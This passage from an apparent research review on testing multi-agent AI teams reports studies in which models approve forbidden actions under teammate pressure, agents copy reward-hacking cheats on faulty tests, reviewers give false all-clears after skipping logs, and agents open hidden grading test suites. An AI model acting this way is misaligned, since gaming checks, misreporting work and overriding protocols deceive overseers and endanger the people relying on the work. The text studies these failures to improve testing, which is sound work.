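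### More teammates or more work?

Wu and colleagues also enlarged some of the teams. The smallest version has one model and one teammate, so it tests a pair. In a software task, the teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required test. In a hospital task, the teammate asks for a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube, after three have failed and although the protocol forbids another. Every teammate added in the larger versions supports the request. The table shows how often the model approved.

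| Model and task | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, software | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3, hospital | 19% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hospital | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hospital | 0% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The supporters' agreement mattered more than their presence. When fifteen neutral teammates replaced the supporters, Opus approved the request in only 8% of the software runs. Three other models never approved the software request at any team size.

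The pair test already showed Opus's weakness to persuasion, but underestimated how often larger groups would persuade it. If each teammate independently had a 22% chance of persuading the model, at least one of four teammates would succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of sixteen 98% of the time. The actual rates levelled off below 50%, so explaining the increase does not require an additional group effect.

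Kimi looks more like a case that pairwise tests would miss, since it never approved with one teammate. But a pair that fails in 8% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36 runs. If each teammate had a 1% chance of persuading Kimi, sixteen teammates would succeed about 15% of the time, which is more than Kimi's actual rate. No group sizes between one teammate and four were tested, so the results do not show whether a second teammate is enough to change the outcome.

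In another test, failures mainly come from a large workload, even though they appear only in larger teams. The model reviews code and a test log from each teammate, one of which has deleted log entries that would reveal a forbidden edit. Wu and colleagues counted a false all-clear when the model skipped some logs, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave no false all-clears with one or four teammates, but gave them in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen.

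Wu and colleagues then varied the number of teammates and the number of logs separately. The two models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs with sixteen logs and only four teammates present, but in none of the 16 runs with four logs and sixteen teammates. With sixteen logs and all sixteen teammates present, the rate was higher, at 41 of 56, but a planned comparison found little difference between having everyone present (16 of 24 runs) and having twelve teammates away (14 of 24). One agent with sixteen logs and no teammates would probably fail the same way, but the experiment did not include that condition.

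### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents working alone cheated in this way 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, with code that passed the tests labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

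Part of this difference could have a common cause, because if one agent finds a cheat for a problem, others probably would too. A later experiment avoids this confound by directly varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

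One exposure to cheating was enough to make most agents cheat. For GPT-5.6-terra, it cut the share of honest agents from 83% to 42%. If each of the next two exposures had also halved that share, 89% of agents would have cheated after three, but only 68% did. The first exposure therefore had the largest effect, whereas with a threshold, an agent would ignore one cheating teammate but copy two.

Pair tests suit this kind of failure well. The agents saw their teammates' cheats only through a file, so a tester could even use one live agent and a saved record. The example cheat has to be realistic, though. In one comparison, agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Testing each model separately also matters, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

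One apparent team effect also occurred in single agents. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of those working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 when it was removed.

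Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread further. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread on the first problem is an interaction chain. The experiments with single records explain how each link works, but they don't show how far a chain will extend on a new task.

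The influence of a warning is a better candidate for a three-agent effect. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated too. When another teammate then warned that the test was faulty and cheating was against the rules, 12 of 80 (15%) did. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, so a warning without a cheater could lower the rate by at most about 7 points. Adding the separate effects would therefore give a forecast of at least 69%, compared with the observed 15%.

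The two effects might add up on a log-odds scale. The warning cut the odds of cheating to about a twentieth, and the same cut would reduce a 7% rate to about 0.4%. A pair test with a few dozen runs could show that the warning helped, but could not measure a rate that low. In a separate experiment, the warning was much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

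Vaid also found that 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Vaid did not test a condition with one failing teammate, so the smallest group that produces this effect is unknown.

### A bias that appears with six agents

Sometimes a result appears only in larger groups, even though the agents meet only in pairs. In Flint et al.'s experiments, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its recent meetings, and new pairs keep playing until the whole population uses one word.

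For one of the eleven word pairs, populations of Llama 3.1 agents usually settled on a different word from the one a single agent preferred, but only when there were six or more agents. In smaller populations, early choices largely decided the outcome, so the group tended to settle on the word its agents initially preferred. In larger ones, early choices mattered less than how the agents responded to their memories of past meetings.

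Flint et al. measured how likely a single agent was to pick each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched runs with real language models. The change at six agents therefore follows from single-agent responses and a rule for who meets whom. Testing a pair alone would give the wrong forecast, but a tester with those measurements could predict the change without running six agents.

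The population size at which one word always won was two for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". No single team size would therefore be a safe upper limit for tests of this kind.

### Compromise in larger teams

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks. These losses are relative to an ideal team that gets a question right whenever at least one member does, although the paper describes them as losses against the team's best member. The table gives both comparisons, in percentages of questions correct.

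| Benchmark | Best single member | Team | Team given a hint about who knows most | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The last column shows 100% minus the joint failure rate, a score no real team can be expected to reach. Teams lost two points or less relative to their best member on four of the benchmarks, which is small enough to be due to chance with 100 questions per benchmark. The loss was large only on MATH-500. With the hint, teams beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, although a real team would rarely have such good information about each question.

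The evidence about team size comes from different tasks, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. Pappu and colleagues gave the official reasoning to only one agent, the expert. Teams of four had 79% more error than the expert alone, and telling them which agent was the expert did not help. The researchers also tested teams of two and eight, and the gap grew with team size on all three tasks.

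The growth alone does not show that three or more agents do something that two do not. Suppose the expert's ranking has an error of 10, every other agent makes the same mistakes and has an error of 50, and the team averages all the rankings. A team of two then has an error of 30, a team of four has 40, and a team of eight has 45. A tester could see from the pair that the expert's ranking counts no more than the other agent's, and correctly forecast the errors of the larger teams.

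The conversations suggest that something like this happened. On two of the tasks, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 between compromise and the gap. Teams that deferred to the expert did better. Pappu and colleagues tested the pairs needed for a pairwise prediction, but did not report whether the pairs' results could have predicted how the larger teams performed.

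### When three or more agents hold the facts

Some tasks require information from more than two agents, so no pair can reach the right answer alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate. All of them know facts that favour the wrong towns, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two know facts that together suggest the tunnel to East Town is blocked. Any two agents can rule out at most one of the wrong towns.

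Across 15 models, teams were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents did not know that their information differed, and they tended to agree on an answer before the missing facts came up. For GPT-4.1, making every agent disclose everything in the first round raised accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them.

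Reaching the right answer in a HiddenBench task takes all four agents, but the failure to share facts could appear with only two. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, pairs of agents also failed to ask for missing facts. In a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, one scripted teammate held the deciding fact. Open-weight models passed only 30% of those tests, compared with 88% for the flagship models. A tester could also divide the four facts of a HiddenBench task between two agents.

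Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 in teams of different sizes. Accuracy after discussion was 51% with three agents, 32% with four and 2% with seven. Some decline is expected even if larger teams don't fail in any new way, because more facts have to be shared. If each agent independently shared its fact 80% of the time, the chance of all the facts being shared would be 51% with three agents, 41% with four and 21% with seven.

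The actual decline was steeper, which could mean that agents are less likely to share in larger teams. But teams of different sizes worked on different tasks, so the extra decline may reflect harder tasks. The study used only seven tasks for teams of three agents and five for teams of seven, and it tested no pairs. *Consilience* (2026), a follow-up study, also concludes that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better collective reasoning. It cites a review of human studies in which groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

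### Does a majority have more influence than its members?

Pair tests could miss a failure if three teammates are more persuasive together than their separate effects would suggest. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s put a volunteer among people who deliberately gave the same wrong answer to an easy question. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the group's influence reached full strength with a majority of three, when volunteers gave wrong answers 33.3% of the time.

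Language models differ in how they respond to a dissenter. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes tests that placed each model with six other agents. Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer, but 32.6% of the time when only three did. The rate rose especially sharply between five and six, which suggests that a single dissenter can weaken a majority by more than one vote. This would be a higher-order interaction, since the dissenter changes the influence of the others. Qwen2-72B, however, conformed more often when one agent dissented (39.9%) than when none did (30.0%).

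Because the number of other agents stayed at six, a smaller majority also meant more dissent, so these results do not separate the effect of majority size from the effect of dissent. Adding peers to a group that is already large may have little effect. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared five peers with ten and often found no significant difference, and in many cases five had more influence. Models readily switched to a wrong answer close to their own, but hardly ever to one far from it.

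A tester can study such effects without running a team. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses seven lines of text in the prompt to represent seven peers who all give the same wrong answer. Showing a single model one, two or three such lines would reveal any threshold in the number of peers, provided that the model responds to invented peers as it does to real ones.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a similar approach to forecast groups of 50. One agent at a time sees how many others hold each of two opinions and then chooses one. If *m* is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B, the chance that the agent chooses A is

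*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is the agent's own preference. The formula fitted nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. When 95% of the group already holds B, the agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans slightly towards A. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested with one model, Gemma 3 27B, could trap a group in this way. In one run, they added 35 agents with the same fixed opinion to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept that opinion.

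The formula contains only pair effects on a log-odds scale, although this looks like a failure of the whole group. The log-odds of choosing A are 2β(*m* + *h*), so each agent that holds A raises them by the same amount, and each that holds B lowers them equally. On a percentage scale, one peer's effect depends on which options the others hold, as with the doubling error rate. A test with only one peer would show just the two ends of the curve, where all the other agents agree. Varying the vote counts shown to one agent would show the rest. De Marzo and colleagues' forecasts based on β and *h* closely matched the tipping points of real groups.

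### A norm that spread in pairs but not in trios

The largest reported difference between pairs and trios comes from Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They simulated 100 agents, 5% of which started out following a new norm. By the end, 91% followed it when agents met in pairs, compared with about 2% when they met in trios.

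These agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. In a pair, an agent had a 5% chance of adopting the norm from a partner that already followed it. In a trio, an agent adopted the norm only if both of the others already followed it, so a lone follower could never spread it.

The comparison changed the rule along with the group size, so it does not show that trios resist norms. Under the pair rule, the norm would probably have spread faster in trios than in pairs, because each agent met about eight others per round in trios and about three in pairs. The majority requirement also creates a threshold. When 15% of the agents started with the norm, 97% of agents in trios ended up following it.

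Even the difference in adoption rules does not fully explain the gap. When five of 100 agents follow the norm, the published rules imply about 0.7 new followers in the first round with pairs and 0.8 with trios. Those rules only add followers, but the share of followers with trios fell below the initial 5%, so agents must also have been able to drop the norm. Lu and colleagues include this loss in their equations but give no rate for it in their description of the simulation.

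In separate tests by Lu and colleagues, agents running on 22 language models discussed whether technical posts should always state a confidence level. Under identical conditions, almost no GLM-5 agents ended up supporting this norm, while almost all GPT-5.4 agents did. At least a quarter of the agents supported it from the start, so these tests did not repeat the 5% comparison. Lu and colleagues stress that one measure of group structure was nearly the same for every model, but that measure depends only on which agents shared a discussion, which the experimenters had decided in advance.

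## How can group-level failures be found without testing every group?

The surest way to learn how many members a failure needs is to run every possible group. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did this with five components of one agent rather than five separate agents. The components were planning instructions, tools, a working memory, a format for structured reasoning, and a reflection step in which the agent checks its own progress.

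Liu tested all 32 combinations of the five components, including none, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Over ten runs, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233 and the agent with all five components scored 0.177, so adding the other four components lowered the score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the two agents scored almost the same (0.396 and 0.398).

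### Did pair results improve the forecast?

Liu fitted two formulas to the 32 scores. The first has a term for each component, and the second adds a term for each of the ten pairs. To test each one, Liu left out one combination at a time, fitted the formula to the other 31 and predicted the missing score. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the first formula scored 0.872 and the second scored 0.748.

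The pair formula did worse because it has 16 adjustable numbers for 32 scores, so it partly fits noise. In a balanced experiment like this one, leaving out each combination in turn multiplies the unexplained variation by 1/(1 − *p*/*n*)², where *p* is the number of adjustable numbers and *n* is the number of scores. That factor is about 1.5 for the individual formula and 4 for the pair formula. The pair terms cut the unexplained share from 8.4% to 6.3%, but they needed to cut it to about 3.2% to predict left-out combinations as well as the individual formula. The components may well interact in pairs, but 32 scores were too few to measure ten pair effects.

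The outcomes were also easy for the individual formula to predict, because whether the agent has tools accounts by itself for about 86% of the variation in Liu's table of results. The tools included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without them scored near zero whatever else they had. The results of any team with one indispensable member would look similarly predictable.

Leaving out one combination is an easier test than a true pairwise prediction, because most of the larger combinations stay in the data. Liu's table also allows the harder test. The next table shows forecasts for every combination of three or more components, calculated from the dividends of the smaller combinations.

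| Components in the combination | Average error, using individual results | Average error, using individual and pair results |
|---|---|---|
| Three (ten combinations) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Four (five combinations) | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Five (one combination) | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Using pair results made predictions slightly better for groups of three components and much worse for larger groups. For all five components, the pairwise prediction is an impossible −0.22, while the actual score in that run was 0.21. Nine of the ten pair dividends are negative, mostly because a second component adds less than it would alone, and the prediction subtracts all nine in full. It also multiplies the random error in each single-component score by three.

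### A three-way effect that shrank

The largest interaction Liu found was among tools, reasoning and reflection. In one run its dividend was +0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. The dividend was about zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about −0.05 when calculated from Liu's scores for a larger Llama model on HotpotQA. Liu calls the effect exploratory.

Liu compares the trio's score of 0.271 with a "pairwise prediction" of 0.145. That figure takes the score for tools alone and subtracts the separate losses from adding reasoning and adding reflection. It leaves out how reasoning and reflection combine with each other when there are no tools. By the usual definition, the pairwise prediction is

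0.217 + 0.212 + 0.054 − 0.284 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = 0.097

The first three numbers are the pair scores, the next three are the single scores, and the last is the score with no components. The dividend of 0.175 follows this definition, so only the stated prediction is wrong.

The gap between 0.271 and 0.145 still means something. It is 0.126, and it measures whether reasoning and reflection do better together than their separate effects suggest when the agent already has tools. Liu ran the same four configurations ten times, and the averages give a much smaller figure:

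0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045

If the four averages vary independently, the standard error is about 0.02, so the effect may be real but is roughly a third of the first estimate. Liu's ten-run table covers only configurations with tools, so it isn't enough to recalculate the full dividend. If the scores without tools stayed the same, the dividend would fall to about 0.09.

Some shrinkage was likely because Liu singled this effect out for being the largest, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. A tester who gets a surprising result from a trio should rerun the trio before trying to explain the result.

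### The cost of precision

In the earlier three-agent example, reducing the dividend's standard error to 5 percentage points would take about 640 runs of each of the seven groups. With success rates near 50%, a single run has a variance of about 0.25, so the same precision would take 7 × 0.25/0.05², or 700 runs of each group and 4,900 in all. A four-agent dividend would take 1,500 runs of each of 15 groups, or 22,500 in all. Measuring every three-agent dividend among ten agents would take 122,500 runs, because there are 175 groups of one, two or three agents and each needs 700 runs.

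Measuring the trio's own success rate to the same precision takes only 100 runs, far fewer than finding out whether its failure goes beyond what its pairs predict. A developer who only has to decide whether to deploy the trio can usually measure just the success rate.

Measuring dividends takes fewer runs if every group gets the same tasks. Some of the random variation comes from differences in task difficulty, and that part mostly cancels in the alternating sum. If the results of any two groups on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, measuring the three-agent dividend would take 400 runs of each group instead of 700.

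### Choosing which groups to run

A tester who can't run everything has several designs to choose from. The table compares them for ten agents, which can form 1,023 groups.

| Design | Groups to run | What the tester can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single agents and pairs, plus 30 random trios | 85 | Roughly how common trio failures are | Includes any particular trio only 25% of the time |
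| The full team, then the team without each member | 11 | Which members a known failure needs | Misleading if the failure has several possible causes |
| Three-way covering array | 13 | Whether any three members' presence or absence triggers an obvious failure | Doesn't identify the three |
| Random groups of all sizes, for sparse regression | Perhaps 60 to 110 | Forecasts for groups nobody ran | Rare exceptions |
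| The intended team only | 1 | How often that team fails | Says little about other teams |

Testing random trios is a good way to estimate how common trio failures are, but it is less good for finding rare failures. If 12 of the 120 possible trios of ten agents were bad, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 97% of the time. In the earlier experiments on agent updates, 18 of 716 trios were unsafe although every smaller combination was acceptable. At that rate, ten agents would have about three bad trios, and a sample of 30 would miss all three 42% of the time.

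Removing members one at a time is most useful after the full team has failed. If the failure needs A, B and C together, it stops when any of them is removed and continues when anyone else is. Testing ten reduced teams is then enough to identify the trio. But if two members would each start a spread of cheating, removing one leaves the other to start it, so neither seems responsible. Removing an agent can also give the others more work, which can itself cause failures, as it did with the false all-clears in long log reviews.

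Liu's results show how noise can make this design misleading. In the single run, removing memory from the full agent raised its score from 0.210 to 0.254, the best result of the five removals. Over ten runs, the agent without memory scored 0.170 and the full agent 0.177. Removing one component at a time also couldn't show that tools alone did best, because that configuration requires removing four components.

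### Covering arrays

Software testers also face more combinations than they can test. A program with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. Testers often use a covering array, a short list of tests chosen so that every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, appears in at least one test.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a set of 13 tests for ten on/off settings that covers all eight on/off patterns of every three settings. Testing every combination of the ten would take 1,024 tests. If each setting is an agent that is present or absent, the 13 tests are 13 groups of various sizes. In the kitchen example, at least one test would have the toaster, the coffee maker and the microwave all on, and the breaker would trip.

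This works well for ordinary software because most faults depend on only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. According to NIST, one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. They also reviewed earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

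Pair testing did worse in some programs. Kuhn and colleagues report that in planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pair tests detected more than 80% of two kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. According to NIST's guide, pair testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

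These figures are encouraging for AI teams but don't apply to them directly. The conditions were mostly input values and settings, not agents that respond to each other. The studies could only count faults that somebody had already found, and faults that need many conditions are harder to find. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and most conversations between agents depend on such sequences.

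Agent failures are also more random than those of ordinary software, which usually fails every time the right conditions are present and so needs only one run per test. If a trio of agents fails in only 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, or 767 runs to test all 13 groups that often. An extra member can also hide a trio's failure, as when a teammate warned the others not to cheat. A three-way array may never test the trio without that member.

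An array's coverage also depends on how the tester divides the system into settings, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out in a study of systems that answer questions about images. If the tester treats an agent's model and prompt as one setting, a two-way array includes every model-prompt combination of one agent with every model-prompt combination of another. If the model and prompt are separate settings, the array can be smaller but may miss some of these four-part combinations. *M$^3$-Test* therefore evaluates a set of tests by the failures it exposes as well as its coverage.

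For teams with fixed roles, a tester can also check which connections the tests have used. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents each system as a graph of agents and tools, with links for handing over work and for allowed or restricted tool use. Its benchmarks contain 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 items to check. A team can complete its tasks while many of these links are untested, so a high success rate is a poor measure of test coverage.

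### Forecasting the groups nobody ran

Sparse regression relies on most possible group effects being close to zero. The tester runs a random sample of groups and fits a formula that includes many possible effects. A penalty on the total size of the effects pushes most of them to zero, so the formula can include more effects than there are test results.

The best test of this idea comes from biology. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, made all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate a blue fluorescent protein from a red one, and measured how brightly each glowed. They could reproduce almost all the variation (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect) with 260 effects, some involving as many as seven mutations. Using only individual and pair effects gave 0.87. A random 6% to 11% of the combinations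 was enough to estimate the most important effects and accurately predict the brightness of the other combinations. For ten agents, the same share would be about 60 to 110 groups, but nobody has shown that AI teams can be predicted from so few effects.

The result depended on how Poelwijk and colleagues defined an effect. Each of the 260 effects was an average over all combinations of the other mutations. When they measured effects from one starting point, just as dividends are measured from the empty team, the significant effects predicted no better than guessing the average. Dividends help explain why a particular trio surprised the tester, but averaged effects are better for predicting many untested groups from a few terms.

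Skwara, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically learning the functional landscape of microbial communities*, applied a similar method to six sets of experiments on bacteria. They fitted the effects of individual species, then added pairs, then trios, and tested each formula on communities they had left out. With pair effects included, the formulas explained around 80% of the variation in measures such as how much starch the left-out communities broke down. In the one dataset that covered all 63 combinations of six species, individual effects accounted for about 78% of the variation, pairs for 16%, and larger groups for the remaining 6%. In the conference paper *Predicting microbial community compositions using compressive sensing*, Arya, George and O'Dwyer reported more optimistic results, recovering the make-up of communities from about 1% of the combinations, but they used synthetic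 data.

A tester must also decide whether to start with small groups or sample all sizes. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, tested image and text classifiers on inputs with several distortions at once, such as blur and low contrast. They trained a forecasting program on tests with one or two distortions and used it to predict accuracy with three or four. Its error, averaged over groups of tests, was below 7%, and starting with the simplest tests worked better than sampling at random. Poelwijk and colleagues recommend sampling at random instead. The recommendations may differ because adding distortions usually lowers accuracy steadily, while one mutation can reverse the effect of another.

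The forecasting program used by Arif and colleagues is a random forest, which averages results from its training data. It therefore cannot predict a collapse much worse than any in the tests of single agents and pairs, and such a collapse happens in the kitchen.

Testing small groups first is safer if the effects seen in large groups also show up in smaller ones. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that they often do inside language models. When several parts of an input jointly affected the output, smaller sets of those parts usually had effects too. The paper's method used this pattern to cut the number of model runs to a tenth of what an earlier method needed. However, the finding is about parts of a prompt, not agents. A tester who examines only trios whose pairs already look unusual would also never run the kitchen's three appliances together.

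### Testing the intended team

If a developer has already chosen a team, running that team is usually the best use of the test budget. Suppose the team completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

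Clean pair tests can't give this assurance, however many are run, because the team could still be like the kitchen. The bound also needs no assumption about scale, and it holds whether the failures come from influence, a common cause or a group effect.

The upper bound is valid only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 tasks, and the team always does the same thing on a given task, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 9.5%. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the team will meet in use.

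### A stepwise procedure

A developer with many possible teams can use forecasts to narrow the choice and direct tests to check it.

1. Choose the outcome, the scale and the largest acceptable error before running any groups. Set aside some groups for judging the forecasts, including groups larger than those used to make them.
2. Run every agent alone on the same tasks. If the agents will answer separately in use, these results already give the joint failure rate of any team, as in Chen's data on 67 models, and no pair tests are necessary.
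3. Fit the individual effects and forecast the groups set aside.
4. Add pair effects, with a penalty that keeps weak ones near zero. Keep them only if the forecasts improve.
5. Run a random sample of trios, plus any trio that gives particular cause for concern, and add trio effects on the same condition.
6. Choose a team, then run it on new tasks until the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough.

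The final estimate of accuracy should come from groups that weren't used to compare the formulas, because the formula that did best in the comparison may have done so partly by luck. Liu's pair formula would have failed at step 4 and the bacterial formulas would have passed, so using the procedure doesn't require assuming how much pairs matter.

When failures are rare, a method that predicts success for every group can have a low average error and still miss every failure. The tester should therefore also look at the largest individual errors and rerun the groups where they occurred.

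The procedure also assumes that the tasks and the agents stay the same. In Liu's tests, tools alone was the best configuration on HotpotQA, but on the mathematics problems it scored 0.22, compared with 0.43 for tools with reasoning and reflection. Agents that keep notes or copy successful teammates can change after the tests end, and forecasts based on those tests may then no longer apply.

### Measuring teams as they work

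Records of live runs can reveal some of what earlier tests missed. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages, file reads and file writes of programming teams in 1,902 runs. Nearly all the runs had one to eight agents, and a few had sixteen. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automatic test suite graded the finished code.

In one task, the agents divided eight steps equally. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight failed all ten, always because two neighbouring steps handled rounding differently. In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and reconciled the instructions. In teams of eight, the two steps belonged to different agents, who discussed rounding in every run but never agreed on how to do it.

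The mismatch was between two agents, although this looks like a failure of large teams. Testing the owners of those two steps as a pair would probably have found it. The two-agent teams did not reveal it because they divided the work differently. Pair tests of a pipeline therefore need to give each agent the same responsibilities it will have in the full team.

The log shows where one agent's work meets another's, but explaining the failure also required the instructions and transcripts. The log was weak as a general warning system, since differences in messaging and file use explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Failed runs tended to have more messages, but problems in those runs may have caused the extra messages rather than resulted from them.

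Repeated runs of the same setup varied a lot. With ten runs, a success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Destefanis and Aste ran many configurations in two separate sessions with identical prompts, and one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. A monitor whose baseline came from a single session could raise many false alarms.

The logs were more useful for finding behaviour that the grades did not measure. In 234 of the main runs, agents opened the hidden test suite that would grade their work, although nobody had told them to look for it. Destefanis and Aste then ran 244 more teams with a harmless decoy in its place, and agents opened the decoy in 80% of those runs. The true figure may be higher, because the logs do not record files that agents open through the command line.
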